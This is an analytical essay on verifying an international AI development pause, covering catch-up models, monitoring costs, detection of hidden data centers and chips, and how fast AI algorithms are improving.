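In May 1989 a group of American officials assessed how to verify the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States was then negotiating with the Soviet Union. In Gan's summary, they separated the questions of whether the United States could collect the information, whether any cheating would be strategically significant, and whether there would be time for countermeasures. *SALT II*, a declassified paper on an earlier treaty, had used a similar test. Intelligence had to reveal a covert attempt to develop and suddenly deploy weapons in strategically significant numbers, but it didn't have to catch every small departure from the treaty's text.

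The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study for Congress, found broad agreement in both parties that START monitoring had to meet the standard for effective verification, which was timely detection of militarily significant violations. There was less agreement about which violations were militarily significant. The study concluded that there is no objective or quantifiable answer to how much verification is enough.

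Each superpower had more than 11,000 strategic warheads at the time, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed much. The Office of Technology Assessment also listed ways to stay ready for larger violations, such as continuing permitted weapons research and keeping factories that could build beyond the treaty's limits. In 2010 the State Department judged that Russian cheating on a successor treaty, New START, would matter little, partly because the United States could add warheads to its own missiles. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Senator John McCain asked General Kevin Chilton what the point of the treaty was in that case. Chilton replied that cheating would have an effect, but that the United States would detect significant cheating.

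A state that discovers an AI breakout has no comparable reserve. It has to restart its own program and hope it is not too late. However, START's negotiators were not expected to limit how many silo-based missiles each side could make and store, so either country could have built up a legal stockpile and then deployed it suddenly. An AI pause might leave a similar opening if countries can keep adding chips during it.

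### How a follower catches a leader that has stopped

Gan's model has a leading country and a follower. The follower advances partly through its own research, which adds an amount a to its capability each month. It also learns from the leader's work, a process called diffusion, which closes a share δ of the capability gap each month. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, a gap of G shrinks by a + δG a month, and the follower catches up after

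ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment when the leader stops.

The AI Futures Project suggested a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months. A follower six months behind and keeping pace would close the gap in six months if it continued at the same speed, but it slows down because it has less to copy as it gets closer. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, u is about 3.9 and δ is about 13 percent. The follower closes 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

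These figures imply that the follower gets about 80 percent of its progress from the leader. With the same catch-up time, the implied share would be 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured this share directly. In Gan's full model, where research accelerates as AI improves, the share starts at 81 percent.

### Why the window shrinks while the gap stands still

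If both countries pause, the capability gap stays the same, but Gan assumes that each country's stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. Quadrupling the chips doubles the speed of research, so a secret program that starts a year into the pause does its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. Doubling a in the formula cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and doubling it again cuts it to 5.1. The full model gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. The time falls by about half over two years, instead of three quarters, because extra chips don't speed up diffusion.

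Gan sets the response window for a breakout by the follower to this catch-up time, minus any time the leader needs to restart. The window for a breakout by the leader stays at 12 months in the main example. The table also shows how long the leader could take to respond to a finding before the necessary monitoring became too expensive.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from complying, after the monitoring bill | Longest affordable delay in responding |
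|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 5.1 months |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | 3.4 months |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 | 1.7 months |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 6 days |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | None |

The two states will pay for at most 0.0556 findings a month. That rate deters cheating only while the window is at least 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556), and the window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. At month 24 inspectors could still deter a breakout, but paying them would leave each state with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from an open race. Gan calls this limit the agreement clock.

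A treaty that kept monitoring at its opening level would fail much sooner. At 0.0319 findings a month, the chance of timely detection falls to 28 percent by month 6, below the 32 percent needed. A fixed deadline for detection has the same weakness. If the treaty required inspectors to discover any violation within a year, and the follower began a secret program in month 12, inspectors who found it ten months later would have met the requirement. But the follower would have passed the leader more than a month before they found it.

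### Better evidence or an earlier response

A one-month delay in checking a finding, debating it or restarting a program moves the last date for cooperation from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9.

Careful responses that reduce false alarms therefore shorten the time the agreement can last. If inspectors take a month to confirm an alarm, the agreement lasts about four months less. When a party is cheating, a running score of the evidence takes about seven months on average to reach 20, the threshold for declaring a violation. That is soon enough at the start of the pause, but by month 18 the follower would need only about seven months to catch up.

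Cheaper monitoring leaves more time for investigation. In this example, the pause is due to end after 36 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 with an immediate response and until month 25.4 with a two-month delay. After month 31.8, the planned restart would come before a secret program could catch up.

Gan suggests deadlines for detection that get shorter during the pause. Governments could then investigate thoroughly in the first year and respond faster in the second. But in the second year they would have to act on weaker evidence, when a mistaken restart could set off a faster race. They could also save time by keeping staff and clusters ready to restart, much as the Office of Technology Assessment proposed for missile factories, but a government planning a breakout would make the same preparations.

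### Rivals closer in strength

The follower in the main example is weak. Its own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of its chips, and it relies on copying for most of its progress. A follower that does more of its own research is more dangerous during a pause, because its research speeds up as it adds chips and, unlike copying, doesn't slow down as it closes the gap.

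| Type of rival | Response window at the start (months) | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81% of progress copied | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 61% copied | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Six months behind, 41% copied | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, equal computing power, nothing copied | 4.4 | Never |
| Level with the leader, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
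| Level with the leader, a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |

Between near equals, whether there is an agreement at all can depend on the cost of monitoring. Deterring the rival that is six months behind and has equal computing power takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the main example. But if monitoring cost half as much, the states could afford an agreement whenever the window was at least 3.45 months, so this pair could at least begin one.

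When two rivals are level, a cheat is ahead as soon as it starts, so a successful breakout has to mean more than taking the lead. Gan treats a lead as decisive if it is as large as the progress a full-speed program would make in a given number of months at the start of the pause. A secret program could make 12 months' worth of that progress in 7.0 months if it started after one year of pausing, and in 3.9 months if it started after two.

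How long cooperation lasts also depends on how the leader and follower expect to split strategic control in an open race. If the leader would win 55 percent instead of half, the follower would get less from both racing and restraint, while the prize for a breakout would stay the same. The follower would be more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring, and cooperation would end at month 10.8. If the leader would win 45 percent, cooperation would last until month 25.7.

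The leader can lengthen the window by guarding its research. Halving diffusion raises the catch-up time at the start from 12 months to 14.9, if the follower doesn't do its own research to replace what it used to copy. Plan A could shorten the window by making AI research transparent during the pause, which would help each side check the other but might also help the follower learn faster.

### Matched safety research

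An agreement can also last longer if the two countries agree to more than a halt. In the main example, the follower learns about AI safety only half as fast as the leader. Gan considers a treaty that commits the follower to the leader's level of safety research and verifies compliance. In the simulations, this lowers the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month pause by 32 percent, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent.

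In the running example, the same cut lowers the risk under mutual restraint from 10 percent to 6.8 percent and raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes a little less tempting, and the states will pay a little more for monitoring. Together these changes lower the shortest workable window from 6.89 months to 5.44, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The extra inspections are worthwhile if they raise the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

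The calculation applies a simulated reduction to a risk that Gan chose for illustration, so it shows how large the effect might be but can't predict a date. The direction of the effect is more dependable, because both states have more reason to preserve the agreement if safety research makes restraint safer without making a race or a breakout more attractive.

### When a race is too dangerous to threaten

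If the risk is 80 percent, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader's threat to race in response to a breakout becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research. Cooperation holds from then until month 10.4, so the agreement works for about four months.

If a race carries a risk of only 28 percent, the threat to restart it is believable from the first day, but the states gain less from restraint and won't pay as much for monitoring. Cooperation holds for about three days at the usual monitoring cost and for 5.3 months at half that cost. With these payoffs, cooperation requires governments to fear a race enough to pay for inspectors but not so much that they would never restart one.

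### The assumptions behind month 18.9

The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on payoffs that nobody has estimated. If an unanswered breakout were worth 3.5 instead of 3.2, cooperation would end at about month 10. If it were worth 4.0, the states would need a window of 12.5 months to begin an agreement, but they start with only 12. The date also depends on how fast chips grow. If chips doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

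In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes a leader that keeps waiting, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. The assumption most favorable to the pessimists is that the follower wins as soon as it passes the paused leader.

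If arriving first is what counts, a breakout by this follower isn't decisive, and the leader is the country to monitor. A secret program in the leading country would take 18 months to reach that level if it began on the first day, and less if it began later. With the example's other assumptions unchanged, monitoring could deter such a program until month 22.8. The earlier date, month 18.9, applies if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could attack or coerce the leader before the leader caught up.

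### Plan A's five years

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, which includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, wants development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

If the pause began in January 2035, cooperation in Gan's main example would fail in the summer of 2036. Matched safety research would extend cooperation to early 2037. Over a full five-year pause, the response window under Gan's equations would be about 3.5 months after three years, 2 months after four, and 1.2 months near the end. To keep deterrence affordable throughout, the unit cost of monitoring would have to fall from 27 to below 5, and the wronged state would have to respond to a finding immediately.

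A shorter pause might achieve much of Plan A's goals. In Gan's simulations, a mutual pause of 12 months lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 percent to 27 percent, 24 months to 7 percent, 36 months to 2.3 percent and 48 months to 1.5 percent, so most of the benefit comes in the first two years. But if AI progress after the pause took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the risk would be 26 percent with a 24-month pause and 10 percent with a 36-month pause, so the later years would reduce the risk more.

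All these figures assume that the first country to finish somehow removes the danger from the other country's program. Without this assumption, a 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent risk, because the other country still finishes later, with less safety research behind its program. In that case, a pause of any length needs terms for what happens after it ends.

The five-year projection also assumes extraordinary chip growth, since doubling every six months for five years would multiply the stock about a thousandfold. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes economic growth roughly doubling every year even under Plan A's slowdown. But a thousandfold increase in chips would still strain any supply of electricity and factories, and slower chip growth would give the agreement more time.

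### Freezing chip production

If neither country added any chips after the first day of the pause, Gan's equations would give a constant response window of about 15 months, long enough for deterrence to remain feasible throughout the pause. The original 12 months is shorter because it includes growth during the catch-up. If the freeze began after a year of growth, the window would stay at about 10 months, which is still long enough.

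Even under a limit on chips, better research methods could renew the time pressure on detection, since they let the same chips do more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), fits this problem better than a limit on chips alone because it restricts dangerous research as well as the scale of training, and tracks chips to verify compliance. It acknowledges serious drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead in AI, the risk that verification will leak sensitive information, and losses for industry and financial markets.

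A freeze would also make hidden chips more important. When the declared stock is doubling every six months, a fixed cache of smuggled chips soon becomes a tiny part of the total. After years without production, the cache could be a much larger part of the chips either side could use in a race, and the state that complied would have no new chips to respond with. The AI Futures Project calls a complete and permanent pause Plan S and, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, prefers a slowdown that still advances research on aligning and controlling AI.

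Plan A relies instead on supervising the growing stock of chips, and allows training only in audited clusters. Gan's example doesn't include this constraint, because the cheating follower secretly runs its whole normal program. In the model, halving the chips available to a secret program cancels exactly six months of growth, so the agreement lasts six months longer. A five-year pause needs to hold until about month 53, because a breakout begun after that couldn't succeed before the planned restart. With the example's other assumptions unchanged, the pause would last that long if a cheater could secretly use no more than about 2 percent of its country's chips.

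Plan A's supporters think supervision could be that complete. In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports an estimate that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview about the plan, say that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that states could declare. Both figures are just within the limit, but inspectors would also have to account for as large a share of the chips made during the pause.

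Rodriguez and Cox add that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. This is reassuring while the open projects are advancing, as they would be until 2035. During the pause they would not advance, so a covert project could overtake them if it was not detected first.

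## Whether hidden computing capacity can be found

In Gan's model, the two governments buy findings about secret programs at a fixed price, and about 0.03 findings a month will deter a breakout at the start of the pause. Gan does not explain how inspectors would obtain a finding about an undeclared data center. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the control of AI hardware into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing newly made chips into monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls, because the other two tasks start from chips that inspectors know about.

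### Signs of an undeclared data center

AI chips turn their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment this requires most distinguishes a data center from other buildings in a satellite image. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It would fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters but would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which normally serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

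Smaller sites are harder to identify by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container, with cooling units like those on many commercial buildings.

Electricity records offer a second clue, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night while most commercial buildings don't. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and a rival needs the utility's cooperation to see its records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Vibration and noise sensors have to be close to the building, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country.

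Informants are the remaining source of evidence. If each person who knows about a secret site independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent when 1,000 people know and 5 percent when 50 know. Small sites are therefore harder to find through informants, just as they are from the air.

Any wide search also flags buildings that aren't hidden data centers. Suppose a satellite search of a million buildings flags 80 percent of hidden data centers and 1 percent of other buildings, producing 10,000 false leads. If electricity records are equally accurate and their errors are independent of the satellite search's, pursuing only the buildings that both methods flag would leave about 100 false leads but find only 64 percent of the hidden data centers. Pursuing every building that either method flags would find 96 percent but produce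 nearly 20,000 false leads.

### How firm the 10-megawatt line is

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most sites above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody were trying to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to find. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is small by current standards. Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centers, estimates that the largest one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.1 million.

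The 10-megawatt line rests mainly on an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which judges from satellite pictures whether a building is a data center. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a very small sample, since a classifier that caught half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The largest site it missed was 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves say that Clymer's study shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts but does not establish the smallest site that searchers could find.

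Epoch AI's experience suggests that data centers are harder to find than to recognize in an image. Using news, permits, company documents and satellite images, it has located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It was looking only for large sites, so this figure is weak evidence of what a full search could achieve. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centers are too obscure for it to discover, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Nobody is hiding most of these sites, and they are in a country with a free press.

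Satellites also detect heat and cooling equipment, not computing power, and newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Nebraska data center has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028. At the projected 2028 ratio, a site could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents before it reached 10 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide in one place, but say that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

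### Counting chips instead of buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips over relying on the detection of secret data centers. Very few companies can make advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all of them, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines. Inspectors at a few dozen plants could in principle record every new chip and follow it to a monitored site.

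Existing chips would need a census. Governments would declare what they have, inspectors would visit and count the chips, and cameras would then show whether any were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if states allowed the visits. In a more advanced method, each chip would prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. But the chip uses a secret key stored inside it to prove that the reply is its own, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

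The census would start from incomplete records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, and is about the size of Colossus 2. Even a census that missed 1 percent of the chips would leave out about 200,000, enough for 20 sites of 10,000 chips each.

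American export controls have already tested chip tracking against people who wanted to evade it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power left no public trace. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), American rules already require exporters to trace chips through resellers to their final users, but enforcement has gaps. An agreement that China also signed could close some of these gaps by letting inspectors count chips there, though they would still have to find the chips that arrived before the agreement.

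The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how many chips China could divert. According to a passage quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The project gives the true figure an 80 percent chance of falling in this range, though the post says team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

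Those percentages are shares of the world's computing power, so the hidden share of a single country's chips could be much larger. In Gan's example, a five-year pause holds only if the cheating country can secretly use no more than about 2 percent of its own chips. If China had a tenth of the world's computing power, the AI Futures Project's range would be 1 to 14 percent of China's, mostly above that limit. The same problem affects the estimate that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, because the missing 1.5 percent might all be in one country. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Two percent of that is 40,000, which is within the range of hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out.

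### How much computing a violation needs

Whether a hidden site of this size matters depends on what the agreement forbids. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s. The proposal *Building the Pause Button* sets the training limit at 10²⁵ operations, while *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* set it at 10²⁷. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, it would reach each limit in the following time.

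| Limit on a training run | Time with 10,000 H100-equivalents | Time with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 7.9 years | 9.5 months |

A satellite search that reliably finds sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents could therefore support the highest limit, because a smaller site would need most of a decade to exceed it. The search would do little to support the lowest limit, which a site too small for satellites to recognize could exceed within a month. A site could exceed a limit without completing a breakout, but the drafters of low limits are allowing for better methods that will get more from each operation.

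A cheating state might also divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that locations with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from MIRI, considers a network spread over tens of thousands of locations. To catch it, the paper relies on the initial census to leave few spare chips, on whistleblowers, and on inspections of suspicious or randomly chosen places. Technicians would have to visit every location, and the state could never be sure that all of them would keep quiet. The risk of a leak is a strong reason not to build a network that large, but it is a weaker deterrent to a network of ten sites, which would need fewer technicians.

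### How the layers are meant to combine

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips. Two use external devices, with one layer tapping the cables between chips and the other using sensors to measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In a finished system, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so a state that defeated one would still face the others.

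The layers are not equally useful for finding undeclared data centers. A cable tap provides no information about chips it isn't attached to. The technical layers help mainly by accounting for the chips at declared sites, which makes missing chips easier to notice. Informants and spies can lead directly to a hidden building, but Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three personnel layers unclear, because it depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as the main way to find large sites. They differ partly because Baker and colleagues want methods that work against a state determined to hide its computing capacity.

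*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a defender can add layers of monitoring until the risk of exposure outweighs the gain from cheating. A state that wants its cheating to stay secret can't keep attacking the system until something works, because one exposed attempt gives it away. However, a failed attempt gives the state away only if the other government recognizes it. With the error rates used earlier, a single alarm left a 27 percent chance that the rival was cheating, and few governments would treat that as exposure.

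Much of the equipment isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the approaches they examined need years of research and development, though inspectors with enough physical access could often do the same job without them. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems such as checking that a finished chip matches its published design, building enclosures that reveal tampering, and setting up small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure.

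### Three methods that each find one site in five

Suppose satellites, chip records and human sources each have a 20 percent chance of exposing a given hidden data center within a year. None of them alone reaches the 32 percent needed for deterrence in the running example. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three miss the site is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, so the chance that at least one finds it is 49 percent. Any two of them would have a 36 percent chance of finding it, which is also enough for deterrence.

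The result changes when the response window shrinks. After two years of Gan's pause, the window is 5.74 months. If each method is equally likely to succeed at any time, its chance of missing the site throughout the window is 0.8^(5.74/12), or 90 percent. The chance that all three miss it is 73 percent, so the chance of detection is 27 percent, too low to deter. A fourth independent method of the same quality would raise this to 35 percent. With only three, deterrence fails once the window is shorter than about 6.9 months, roughly 19 months into the pause.

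The most doubtful assumption is that the detection methods fail independently. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* compares layered methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. But a small site has less cooling equipment, fewer chips and fewer employees, so its size weakens all three methods at once. Good secrecy could also weaken all three.

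In the table, each method still finds 20 percent of sites in a year on average, but some sites are hidden so well that no method can find them.

| Chance that the site is hidden from all three methods | Chance that each method finds it otherwise | Combined detection within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 49% |
| 50% | 40% | 39% |
| 67% | 60% | 31% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% |

In the third row, detection is just below the threshold even with a full 12-month window. In the last row, the three methods always succeed or fail together, so having three is no better than having one. If more than 68 percent of secret sites are beyond the reach of every method, adding more methods of the same kind can't deter a breakout. A government might therefore do better to fund a weak method that fails for different reasons than to strengthen one it already has.

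### Testing a search against real concealment

Nobody has published a measurement of how often searchers find data centers that a determined state is hiding. To calculate that rate, researchers would need a complete list of the hidden sites, which only the state that hid them has. Studies like Clymer's can use only data centers that somebody already knows about, which are likely to be the easier ones to find. Intelligence agencies may know more, but they don't publish their successes and can't count what they have missed. Baker and colleagues leave whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence out of their main list of open research problems, partly because their research is unclassified.

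They call for pilot programs and red teaming, in which a team plays the adversary and tries to defeat the system. A government could do this on its own territory. One team would hide sites of several sizes, using the resources a state could realistically devote to the task. A second team would search for them with only the information a foreign rival could obtain, and without knowing how many there were. The search should last no longer than the response window, since a later discovery would come too late. Umpires would record when and by which methods each site was found, to show whether the methods tend to miss the same sites. They would also count the buildings that searchers wrongly identified as hidden sites. Electric heaters could stand in for chips in tests of satellites and power records, but a test of human sources would need real staff with secrets to keep.

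The exercise could be fairly small. If the searchers found at least 11 of 20 hidden sites in time, that would be strong evidence that their chance of finding any given site in time was above 32 percent, because searchers with exactly that chance would do so well less than 3 percent of the time. The team would have to hide the sites in different ways, or one good idea could decide all the results. A cheaper exercise could use a region where the government already knows every data center from tax and utility records. It would measure how well the searchers find data centers, but not how well they cope with concealment.

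The government would probably keep the methods secret, but it might publish the score. Deterrence depends on how likely a rival thinks detection is, so a high score would be worth announcing if the rival had some reason to believe it.

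## Whether progress in algorithms can be monitored

A search for hidden chips deters a breakout only while a breakout needs more chips than a state can hide. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for designing and training AI models, reduces the number of chips needed. Satellites and chip inventories cannot detect when a researcher thinks of a better method, because this doesn't involve moving chips or using extra power.

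### Deterring what leaves no trace

When both states race after an alarm, deterrence requires (q − p)D ≥ T − C, where q and p are the chances of an alarm with and without cheating and D is the loss an alarm brings each state. If forbidden research leaves no trace, cheating doesn't change the chance of an alarm, so q equals p and the likelihood ratio is 1. The left side is then zero however large D is, while the right side is still 0.7. Neither harsher punishments nor fines help, because they fall on honest states as often as on cheats.

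A very faint trace is not much better. If research raised the chance of an alarm from 5 to 6 percent, each alarm would have to lower a state's payoff by 70. Even a permanent race would lower it by only 13.5 at a discount factor of 0.9.

But a state can't break out and collect T through research alone. It also has to train a model and use it. If inspectors can't see the research but have a 40 percent chance of catching the training run in time, the whole project has a 40 percent chance of detection, which is above the 32 percent threshold. If the research also leads to better methods that let the state train the model at a smaller site, and the chance of finding it falls to 20 percent, deterrence fails even though the inspectors are as good as before. How long an agreement can last therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve.

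### Why estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts this fall at a factor of 3 to 60. The figure of about 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, and Barnett also cites later estimates by Ho and by Scher.

Much of the disagreement is about scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where this gain came from. They removed well-known innovations from a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed. The innovations they tested explained a gain of less than 10 times, and others from the literature explained a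 further factor of less than 10. Multiplied together, these explain a gain of less than 100 times over 11 years, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

Most of the rest seems to come from methods that help more at larger scale. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the size of real models, the switch to transformers made up nearly three quarters of the progress they could account for, measured in logarithms. That is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

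Estimates also differ in what they count. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public methods and datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, together they nearly halved the computation needed each year. A study of model design alone would miss most of this progress. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models.

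Measured progress in algorithms also depends on the comparison used. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies compare a new model with what last year's methods would have needed to match it. Since the new model is usually bigger, the measured progress includes gains that appear only at the bigger size. In Davidson's invented example, this comparison gives a gain of about 3 times, while testing the new methods at last year's scale gives 2.5 times.

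A treaty needs an estimate of algorithmic progress at the scale at which a cheat can hide. If a method saves a lot of computation in a huge training run and little in a small one, a state that moves its project to a smaller site loses part of the saving. The highest estimates are therefore probably too pessimistic for small hidden sites. But the estimates of 1.5 and 2 times a year leave out gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

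### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models, which companies normally keep secret (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Two days later Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) wrote an analysis of these figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, titled *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data covered 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

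Larger training runs also lower the loss, so this does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research to bigger runs. That would produce a sharp bend in the curve without any change in the pace of research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into units and may not have corrected for it. But that change came with GPT-4o, too early to explain a bend in 2026. The test sample was also small, so the shape of the curve could be partly an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

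The loss began to fall faster in February, but outsiders didn't get the figures until November. A rival that relied on those figures would have used up nine months of Gan's 12-month response window, and a government running a secret program would not publish any.

Pachocki proposes that companies use loss to set common limits. A more efficient training method could keep a model under a cap on computation, but the model would still reach a limit on loss. However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Anthropic also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. Another limitation is that inspectors can measure the loss only of models they are given.

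### What happens to a 10,000-chip project

Suppose a breakout now takes 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size above which satellites can recognize an undisguised site. The table shows how long it takes until the same project can be done in the same time with fewer chips.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Until 1,000 chips are enough | Until 100 are enough | Until 8 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
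| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 11 years | 18 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.5 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 3.1 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months | 21 months |

A limit on training would have to fall as fast as algorithms improve. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁵ operations would have to drop to 10²⁴ after 2.1 years to keep forbidding the same models. The project would still need 1,000 chips at the end of a five-year pause like Plan A's only if algorithms became no more than about 1.6 times as efficient each year.

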